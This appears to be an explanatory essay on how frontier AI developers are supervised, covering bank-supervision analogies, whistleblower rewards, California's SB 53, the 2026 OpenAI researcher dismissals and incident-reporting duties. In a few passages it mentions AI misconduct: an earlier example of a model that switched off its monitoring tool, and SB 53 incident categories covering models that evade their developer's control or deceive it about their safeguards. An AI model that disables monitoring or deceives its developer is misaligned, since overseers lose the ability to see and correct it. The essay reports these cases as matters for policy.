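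- In March 2026 the agencies proposed to make more banks count price falls on their bonds against their capital.
- In April 2026 the Federal Reserve restricted examinations that compare one practice across several banks.

The March proposal would deal with the gap that hid SVB's losses, but the new rating rule would make supervision more lenient. In August 2022, seven months before it collapsed, SVB had acceptable grades for capital and liquidity and a deficient grade for governance. With those grades, it would have counted as well managed under the new rule. Supporters of the changes can fairly reply that examiners had spent too much effort on procedures. Tarullo accepts part of that complaint, but warns that relaxing supervision amounts to "stealth deregulation", because the written rules stay the same and outsiders can't see how officials apply them.

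### What carries over to AI

Several of these pressures would apply to anyone who supervised frontier AI developers. There are so few developers that restricting any of them is a major event, and the break-ins of 2026 showed that they may share a fault. A supervisor who had found that fault at one developer and wanted to halt its testing would soon have faced the same decision about most of the leading companies. In Brown and Dinç's data, governments in that position tended to wait.

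National rivalry could discourage AI regulators from acting, as local unemployment did with state bank supervisors. Stopping a domestic developer does immediate, visible harm, and critics can say that the delay helps China. If the official was right to act, the accident never happens, and nobody can prove it would have. California has a further conflict of interest because most of the companies that SB 53 covers are based there and bring the state jobs and tax revenue.

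Some governments also ask the same body to promote the industry and look for its dangers. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its tasks include testing models for security risks and defending American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The center is not a regulator, so it has no enforcement action to delay, but its staff could still have reasons to present bad test results cautiously.

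The banking evidence gives less reason to worry about officials who hope to join the companies they oversee, but it may not apply to AI. Many banks and consulting firms hire examiners, whereas a frontier AI specialist who leaves government has only a few obvious employers, most of them companies the government would be supervising.

Secrecy will probably be common in AI oversight too. Under SB 53, California's public records law doesn't cover the incident reports the state receives, and an Australian official was willing to give OpenAI a say over what the government published about the Medicare intrusion. The usual defence of secrecy in banking is that news of a cash shortage makes the shortage worse. That defence is much weaker for AI, because news that a safeguard fails doesn't make the safeguard any weaker. The news may help attackers exploit the fault, which is a good reason to keep the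 technical details quiet until the developer has fixed it, but not to hide the supervisor's findings for years.

Prompt corrective action is the hardest part of bank supervision to copy for AI, which has no equivalent of a capital ratio. Regulators can compare two banks' capital, however imperfectly, and a law can set the level at which officials must step in. There is no accepted measure of how close an AI developer is to a catastrophe, and a score on a dangerous-capability test depends on who designed the test and how hard the testers tried. A developer that could choose the measure could also change its assumptions, as Silicon Valley Bank did with its stress test.

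A law could instead require action after a fixed time. If a developer left an urgent finding uncorrected for six months, for example, the supervisor would have to restrict the activity or publish its reasons for not doing so. This would not require agreement about the overall level of danger. SVB would have triggered such a rule long before its capital fell, since it had urgent findings open from June 2020. Officials could still avoid the deadline by labelling a finding as ordinary or never writing it down.

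## Do protection and payment bring insiders forward?

Employees exposed more of the large corporate frauds described earlier than auditors, journalists or regulators did, even though reporting an employer can end a career. Other employees presumably knew and kept quiet. Whistleblower systems are meant to make speaking up safer and more worthwhile, and a complete system has four parts.

A whistleblower hotline does little good if it leads to the manager who caused the problem or to an official who can't demand documents. Confidentiality keeps the whistleblower's name from the employer, while anonymity also keeps it from the person receiving the report, which is safer but makes follow-up questions harder. If the employer finds out anyway, the law can forbid it to sack or harass the whistleblower, though someone who has already lost a job may have to go to court to enforce this protection. A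 reward can make up for losses that no law prevents, such as other companies quietly declining to hire a known whistleblower.

### From tip to award at the SEC

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the main rules.

Suppose an accountant learns that her employer is inflating its sales. She can send her evidence through the SEC's online portal. To qualify for an award, she must send it before the SEC asks her about the subject, and it must come from her own knowledge or analysis. Staff may open an investigation or use her evidence in an existing one. If the case ends in monetary sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC normally posts a public notice, and she can apply for an award. Staff then make a preliminary recommendation on the award, and the commission issues the final order.

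The award is 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects. If the SEC orders the company to pay $10 million but collects only $6 million, the accountant can receive between $600,000 and $1.8 million. She would probably get the full $1.8 million, because the SEC presumes the maximum award when that amount is unlikely to exceed $5 million and the whistleblower has done nothing that counts against her. For larger awards, the SEC weighs how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. In fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Another whistleblower had saved the staff considerable time but received no payment with the final order, because the SEC had not collected any money.

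In the year to September 2026, the SEC received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). A year earlier, it received about 27,000 tips and awarded just over $60 million to 48 people. The number of tips is misleading because two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* reports that the same two sent about 7,000 in 2023, when everyone else sent about 11,000. Tips from everyone else rose to about 15,000 two years later.

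A whistleblower can't count on being paid. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of fiscal 2026, although the year's total later recovered. Future awards may also shrink because they depend on what the SEC wins in court and in settlements. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) reports that the SEC's fiscal 2026 cases led to $1.095 billion in ordered sanctions, a historic low, and that it brought 348 enforcement actions, fewer than half the number in 2023. Someone deciding whether to report in 2026 has to guess how actively the SEC will pursue cases several years later.

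### What 30 known whistleblowers had in common

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, tried to find out what moves people to report wrongdoing, so that governments could design a whistleblower office for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and from the Government Accountability Project. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, press reports and academic work to answer 58 questions about the whistleblower, the wrongdoing and what happened next.

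| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower worked for the organisation at fault | At least 90% |
| Moral motives played a part | At least 87% |
| A grudge played a part | At least 33% |
| Money played a part | 27% |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| The whistleblower's career suffered | 43–57% |

The figures are ranges because some evidence is missing. At least 17 of the 30 suffered retaliation and three cases were unclear, so the share is between 57% and 67%. The most common forms were harassment and unfair dismissal, and at least four people received death threats.

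The finding about moral motives needs some caution because whistleblowers have an incentive to present themselves as selfless. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and looked at what colleagues who stayed silent stood to gain or lose. They found no case in which moral motives were clearly absent, and classed the other four as unclear. Even so, motives are hard to judge from interviews and news reports.

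Many of these people had to overcome strong reasons to keep quiet. Social pressure discouraged them in at least 47% of the cases, fear of retaliation in at least 43%, and doubt that anyone would act in at least 40%. An office that visibly uses its power and staff to follow up tips might reduce that doubt, but protection from retaliation would not.

### What the known cases leave out

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people who succeeded in exposing something. It has no whistleblowers whom everyone ignored, and people who stayed silent appear only as background to someone else's case. Suppose 100 employees know about a fraud and 50 of them feel a duty to report it. Only five employees report it, all of them from that 50. Every whistleblower then has a moral motive, but that doesn't show whether a reward would have brought forward any of the 45 who felt the duty and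 stayed silent, or any of the 50 who felt none.

The sample also favours famous cases. People who stay anonymous rarely become famous, so the true share of whistleblowers who seek anonymity is probably well above 13%. Retaliation may be less common than the sample suggests, because a sacked whistleblower makes a better news story than one whose employer listened. The sample may also overstate the proportion of insiders. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, about 62% of the people who won SEC awards in fiscal 2024 were insiders, and the rest were outsiders such as investors and competitors.

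Thirty cases would leave a wide margin of error even without these biases. If 26 people in a random sample of 30 have moral motives, the share in the whole population could plausibly be between about 69% and 96%.

### Does money matter?

Money was a factor in only eight of the 30 cases, but only four of the whistleblowers had used a legal route that could have paid them. The sample therefore provides little evidence about what rewards can do.

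The evidence from healthcare is better. Under the qui tam provisions of the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has cheated the government and keep a share of the money recovered. Among the corporate frauds described earlier, employees exposed about three times as large a share in healthcare, where these rewards are often available, as in other industries. This comparison is not an experiment, though, and employees might have exposed more healthcare fraud even without a reward, because many of them handle the paperwork that billing fraud leaves.

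In laboratory experiments, too, people were more likely to report wrongdoing when they could earn a reward, according to Wallmeier's 2023 review, as summarised by Beri and Baker. The experiments conflict on whether money "crowds out" moral motives, making people who would have reported out of conscience less willing to do so once they are offered payment.

Whistleblowers who stand to gain money still tend to give moral reasons for reporting. Beri and Baker cite a study by Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) of 26 whistleblowers who brought qui tam suits against drug companies. Although the law entitled them to 15–25% of the money recovered, they named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. Half also reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia.

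These findings are compatible if conscience gives people a reason to report and money makes up for part of what they lose by doing so. In an invented example, an engineer would give up $300,000 to see a danger dealt with. Reporting it carries a 50% chance of losing $2 million in future earnings, an expected loss of $1 million, so she stays silent. If her tip had a 5% chance of leading to an award, the award would have to be $14 million to make up the $700,000 difference. At the SEC's top rate of 30%, the government would have to collect about $47 million to pay that much. If she reported after learning of such a reward, she could still truthfully say that she acted out of conscience, because the money alone would not have persuaded her to take the risk.

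Protecting the engineer is a cheaper way to change her decision. If protection halves her chance of losing the $2 million, the gap shrinks to $200,000. A $4 million award would then be enough, and the government would need to collect only about $13 million.

Researchers could get better evidence by studying a law that introduced rewards for reporting one kind of violation but not another. They would compare how often people who knew of each kind reported it before and after the law took effect. If reporting rose only for the rewarded violations, money must have mattered, whatever the whistleblowers said about their motives. Researchers would also have to find some of the people who stayed silent, which would be difficult.

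Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of the fine than the SEC's 10–30%, unless fines are large enough for that share to make up for what whistleblowers give up. They cite a claim by OpenAI's Sam Altman that Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. For a 30% award to match that figure, a regulator would have to collect $333 million. The reward must not exceed the fine, though, because an employee and the company could then arrange a violation and split the profit.

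Paying employees a percentage of the fine also gives them little incentive to report early. A near miss might bring no fine and therefore no award, while an employee who waits for the damage to grow might earn more. The SEC reduces awards to whistleblowers who delay reporting, partly so that it can stop the harm sooner. An AI office could go further and pay a fixed sum for a tip that reveals a serious danger before anyone is hurt.

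### How many tips must an office investigate?

Rewards will also attract people who are mistaken, malicious or just hopeful. Suppose an AI whistleblower office receives 1,000 tips a year, of which 20 describe a real and serious violation. Investigating every tip would take 50 investigations for each true case, so the office screens them quickly first. The screening passes 16 of the 20 true tips (80%) and 98 of the 980 others (10%). The office now needs about seven investigations to find each true case, but it has discarded four true tips.

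The table shows what happens if one of these assumptions changes. All the numbers are invented, and each investigation is assumed to establish the truth.

| Situation | True tips received | Investigations | True cases found | Investigations per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tips, basic screening | 20 | 114 | 16 | 7 |
| True tips are rarer | 5 | 104 | 4 | 26 |
| Screening passes only 5% of the false tips | 20 | 65 | 16 | 4 |
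| A reward doubles the tips to 2,000 | 25 | 218 | 20 | 11 |

In the last row, the reward brings in five more true tips, and the office finds four more cases if it can investigate every tip that passes the screening. If it still has staff for only 114 investigations and picks among those tips at random, it finds about 10 true cases instead of 16. A reward can therefore reduce the number of violations an office finds if the office doesn't also add investigative staff.

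The worry that tips will overwhelm regulators is realistic. Platt (2023), whom Beri and Baker cite, describes an SEC team of 30 to 50 people reviewing tens of thousands of tips a year. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that, according to whistleblowers' lawyers, artificial intelligence is now producing a surge of tips. Some of the extra work is easy to avoid, since an office can group thousands of messages from the same sender. The SEC can also permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five claimants in fiscal 2025.

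False tips do more damage if officials believe them. Suppose a company that breaks a rule has a 20% chance of a fine of 100, and one that obeys is never fined. Obeying then saves a company 20 on average. If false tips lead officials to fine obedient companies 10% of the time, obeying saves only 10. Givati's economic model of rewards also implies that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed.

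A selfish motive is not a good reason to reject a tip, because an official can check a document without judging the sender's character. At least a third of the whistleblowers in the 30 cases seem to have had a grudge, and all of them had something real to report. The sample can't show how often people with grudges are wrong, because it left out failed tips.

### Internal channels and company secrets

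In the 30 cases, half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report to someone outside. According to Beri and Baker, Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2019) found a similar shift from internal to external reporting in Britain. Employers object that rewards encourage staff to go straight to the government before managers can fix the problem, but people often seem to give their employer a chance even when nobody requires them to.

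NAVEX (2024), which sells internal reporting systems, received 1.86 million reports through them in 2023 and took the volume as a sign that many such systems are healthy and trusted. That may be true, but the number doesn't show how many problems managers fixed. A company with few reports could have few problems, or staff who don't trust its hotline.

The SEC doesn't require employees to report internally, but it may pay a larger percentage to those who do. However, employees can lose the reward if they wait too long for managers to respond before telling the SEC. Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower Who Reported Internally Loses Bid for SEC Award* (2026) describes a woman who complained to her company but did not tell the SEC within the required 120 days. In May 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's refusal to make an exception. The safest course is therefore to tell the SEC when reporting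 internally or soon afterwards.

Companies also worry that whistleblowers will reveal trade secrets or information that could help an attacker. Those are reasons to give staff a secure official channel, because a regulator can investigate without publishing anything. All four people in the sample who sought anonymity took their material to journalists or to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, and two of them were later identified. But a regulator that received such material would become an attractive target for hackers, and Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office take precautions to protect its sources' identities.

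SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding communication with the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. A confidentiality agreement may stop an employee from giving evidence of a violation to a newspaper, but her employer can't lawfully use it to stop her from giving that evidence to the SEC. The SEC brought five cases under the rule in fiscal 2023.

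## Can employees of AI companies take what they know to a regulator?

The SEC's ban on gagging clauses helps employees whose evidence concerns securities law, but an employee who discovers that an AI model is dangerous may have no securities violation to report. Until 2024, OpenAI's contracts also gave departing staff a strong financial reason to stay silent.

### What OpenAI asked its staff to sign

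When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise it. He refused and risked losing nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

A non-disparagement agreement can silence people more thoroughly than a confidentiality agreement, because it can forbid criticism that reveals no secrets. A former employee could break a non-disparagement agreement by telling a newspaper that OpenAI takes too many risks, even if every fact in the interview was already public. People with a lot of equity also had the most to lose, and they had often worked there longest and probably knew the most.

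In May 2024 OpenAI removed these terms from its standard exit papers, released most former employees from them and promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements still stopped them from voicing concerns. They wanted companies to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to tolerate public disclosure if that failed.

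In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. The complaint alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower reward. Such terms would probably have broken Rule 21F-17. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and it later published its policy on raising concerns.

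These changes made it easier to criticise OpenAI, but staff still have to keep its secrets, which usually include the best evidence of a hidden danger. A better exit contract also doesn't protect employees who want to stay.

### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but a researcher who finds that a new model can help a novice make a pathogen may not be able to name any law that the company broke by training it. The signers of the 2024 letter gave this as a reason existing protection did not help them.

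California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a manager, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law. New York's equivalent does protect reports of danger, even danger to a single person, and also covers contractors, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out.

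Legislators can close the gap by making more of the dangerous conduct illegal, so that ordinary whistleblower law applies to it, or by protecting people who report the danger itself, and SB 53 does some of both.

### SB 53, clause by clause

SB 53 protects reports of danger only when they come from a "covered employee", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. LawAI thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide. A broad reading covers everyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident, while a narrow reading might cover only a few members of the safety team. Winshell (2025), in *California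 AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility. An employee whose status is unclear may not learn whether the law covers her until she has reported a danger and lost her job.

The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or that the developer has broken SB 53's rules. She doesn't have to be right about either. LawAI considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers.

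The danger itself has to be very large, however. It must result from a catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
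- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A risk of fewer than 50 deaths doesn't qualify, and neither does a cyberattack that a human directs, whatever its size. An engineer who noticed OpenAI's leaky sandbox in June 2026 would have needed reason to believe that it could lead to harm large enough to qualify, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not have been enough. LawAI worries that people will keep quiet because they can't quantify a novel risk.

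The statute's text on FindLaw lists the permitted recipients as the state's attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, and any other covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, outside evaluators, or California's Office of Emergency Services, although companies send their incident reports to that office. LawAI adds that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

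A developer may not enforce a contract that prevents a disclosure to these recipients, so a confidentiality agreement can't lawfully stop a covered employee from telling the attorney general about a catastrophic risk. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice or by writing to them every year.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. If the updates show that nothing is happening, the employee can still go to the attorney general.

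SB 53 lets employees use the internal channel if they act in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. A sincere employee with a weak case could therefore have no claim under the law if her name leaked and the company retaliated. LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify who made an anonymous report. This may be easy when the report is about an unreleased model, because only the people who worked on the model could have made it.

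If a company retaliates, the employee can sue. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider the effect on other employees who might speak up. The state's fine is a much smaller threat, at most $10,000 per violation, which the smallest company in the $500 million group earns in about 11 minutes.

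Employees who aren't covered still have the general statute, and SB 53 gives them more violations to report. The law (full text on GovBuddy's *SB 53*) requires large developers to comply with their published safety frameworks. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An employee in any department who sees the company mislead the public about such a risk can now report it as a breach of state law. This may be SB 53's most useful contribution to detecting concealment, because someone in marketing could notice a false claim as easily as someone in safety.

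### Three people with the same information

Suppose a large developer in California has an unreleased model that can give a novice expert help with a biological weapon. The model is on a poorly guarded server, and hundreds of staff could copy it. Three hypothetical people find out. Priya tests models for biological risks. Tom negotiates the company's data-centre leases and saw a message he was not meant to see. Lena works for an outside evaluation firm and noticed the problem during a test.

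| What they report, and to whom | Priya | Tom | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger, to the attorney general | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| A breach of the company's published framework, to the attorney general | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| The danger, to an outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| The danger, to a newspaper | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

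Priya is protected because biological risk is her job. Whether Tom is protected depends on what the company has published. If its framework doesn't mention access to unreleased models, he can report a danger but not a violation, and SB 53 does not protect him. If the company promised in its framework that only a small team can access them, it is breaking the law by breaking that promise, and the general statute protects him. Employees of a developer with a vaguer framework therefore have fewer violations to report.

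Lena has the weakest position, although her job is to find such problems, because neither SB 53 nor the general statute covers contractors or outside evaluators. SB 53 doesn't forbid her to call the attorney general, but the developer could end her firm's contract the next day without breaking either statute. A long-term contractor who works for one company might persuade a court that she is really an employee.

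Even if Priya kept her job and persuaded an official that the danger is real, the model might stay in place. LawAI observes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken a law, that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

### Europe and Washington

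In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees makers of general-purpose models, opened an online tool that employees can use to report what they know. It accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask the sender follow-up questions. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which already protected people who reported breaches in fields such as financial services and product safety, has also protected those who report breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

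The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and LawAI notes that it extends to family members, which matters when a couple both work in the industry. Under strict conditions, it also protects people who go public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time. Like California's general statute, it covers breaches of the law rather than dangers. This limits the directive less, because the AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach. For staff in California, the directive is probably more useful for giving them somewhere to send evidence than for protecting them from retaliation. Priya could write to the AI Office, but a European court might be unable to help if her employer in San Francisco dismissed her.

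The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Republican senator Chuck Grassley, is broader than SB 53 and has been before the US Senate since May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors across the country who report a security weakness, a violation of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so it would protect both Tom and Lena if their belief was reasonable.

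In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats won both chambers in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts a push for AI safety laws but says divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

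Another federal bill could weaken California's protection without mentioning whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act, which the House is considering, would bar states from imposing their own requirements on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If it cancelled SB 53's transparency rules, most of the violations that people like Tom can now report would no longer be violations. But more protective state laws would survive, according to an explanation of the bill that Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published on 19 November. In 2026, Utah's legislature considered a bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue, but it died in the state senate after the White House opposed it.

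### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He and Balesni had also led an influential paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working on a problem. Wang had helped organise a call by staff across the industry to slow development.

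A month before the dismissals, on 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the phones showed that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. A week later OpenAI summoned each of them to a meeting and fired them.

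The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and believe that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Korbak says he was told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, and objects that "talking to METR was my job" in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it.

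Wang's case is different because it concerns an executive's emails. She says the company had once given her access for her work and did not remove it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. By her account, OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the emails. A spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so the public has no clear reason for her dismissal.

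OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that raising concerns played no part in their dismissals. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It said that Signal was not an approved app, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. In a public statement, OpenAI referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' published letter.

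By the end of October OpenAI had not published its investigation or said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi is sceptical of the company but accepts that it could have legal and ethical reasons for withholding details about former staff. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak to The Information. METR declined to comment.

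On 29 October, twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, asking, among other things, what the three had shared and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

If the researchers brought a claim under SB 53, their internal warnings might help them, but their contacts with METR and Greenblatt probably would not, because the law does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and all three researchers say they raised concerns about new model designs that would be harder to understand or control. They would have to show that these warnings described a specific and substantial danger, which is difficult when a design is still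 under discussion, and that the warnings contributed to their dismissals. OpenAI would then have to prove its own account by clear and convincing evidence, so a lawsuit might reveal more than either side has so far.

Koch and two other advocates for AI whistleblowers complain in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. The criticism has some force, since two days before the dismissals OpenAI had signed a White House accord that commits companies to work with outside auditors. But a company can give evaluators official access and still forbid staff to pass them secrets privately, without contradicting itself. The important question is whether OpenAI's staff could tell what they were allowed to share. In October, Anthropic told its employees to share information with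 METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out its own rules just as clearly.

The dispute also resembles earlier ones that outsiders could not settle. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an earlier OpenAI researcher, claims that the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board.

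### What insiders revealed in 2026

Other employees resigned and publicly explained why. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, days after reading METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. His warning changed the public debate, and the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI soon endorsed the idea of slowing development. But it gave regulators looking for hidden practices little to investigate, because it was mainly about what researchers feared.

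David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI around the time of the dismissals, gave more information that a regulator could check. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 of the company's major launches and led the drafting of its current safety framework. In an essay that thezvi quotes at length, he wrote that in three and a half years he had not, as far as he knew, met a colleague who had worked on aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. A regulator could test that claim by asking OpenAI for its safety staff's employment histories. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI publicly agreed that the AI field had not absorbed enough safety engineering from other industries. Robinson also argued, as many researchers already had, that nobody yet knows how to ensure that more capable models behave safely when unobserved.

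The House Democrats' letter, citing the *New York Times*, says that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The warning, which may have been the most useful of the year, stayed inside the company. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the problem was not only that staff misread technical alerts, because some of OpenAI's leaders had heard a specific complaint about the weakness that later let the attack go unnoticed. The lawmakers add that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress on 31 August.

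A regulator that had received the same complaint in the spring could have asked to see the monitoring. But the two employees would have had good reason to hesitate before going to one. Poor monitoring was not clearly illegal, and they could not have known that it would lead to an attack on a real company, let alone a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 describes.

### Why fear reduces detection either way

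Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute and his evidence is second-hand, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Staff know that three researchers who criticised the company's direction lost their jobs on the same afternoon, and they can't see the evidence against them.

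A small rise in perceived risk can stop someone from reporting. Suppose an engineer would give up $100,000 to get a danger dealt with, and losing her job would cost her $2 million. If she thinks reporting carries a 2% chance of dismissal, the expected cost is $40,000, so she reports. After the dismissals, she considers OpenAI's account and the researchers' account equally likely to be true. Her risk is still 2% if OpenAI's is true, but 10% if the researchers' is. Her overall estimate rises to 6% and the expected cost to $120,000, so she doesn't report.

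In the earlier example of a model that switched off its monitoring tool, news of the event had a 50% chance of leaving the company, and 12% of such events led to an inquiry. If fear cut that chance to 30%, only about 7% would lead to one. Fear might hinder an evaluator working inside the company even more, because evaluators depend on staff to mention things the evaluators would not know to ask about.

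A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets. Otherwise it would probably tell fewer employees about its most sensitive work, and fewer people could report a danger. But the more vaguely it explains a dismissal, the more kinds of conduct its staff will avoid to be safe. If it names the rule that someone broke, the others know what they can still do. OpenAI's staff know only that the offence involved sensitive information, and that description covers almost everything a regulator would want to hear.

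## What must AI companies report, and what falls outside the duty?

Incident-reporting laws put the duty on the company, so reporting doesn't depend on a frightened employee deciding to speak. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted such laws for frontier AI developers. The laws cover fewer events than their supporters hoped, and California officials concluded that their state's reporting duty did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

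California's SB 53 follows a principle that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that regulating AI too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore relies on developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and on public bodies to check the companies' claims. Incident reports should supply part of that evidence.

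### What the laws require

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
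- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. Mint's *California enacts AI safety law targeting tech giants* gives the example of a model that lies about how well its safeguards prevent it from helping to build a bioweapon.

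The developer has 15 days to report after discovering an incident. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report to the state needs to give only the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer can choose whether to send more information later.

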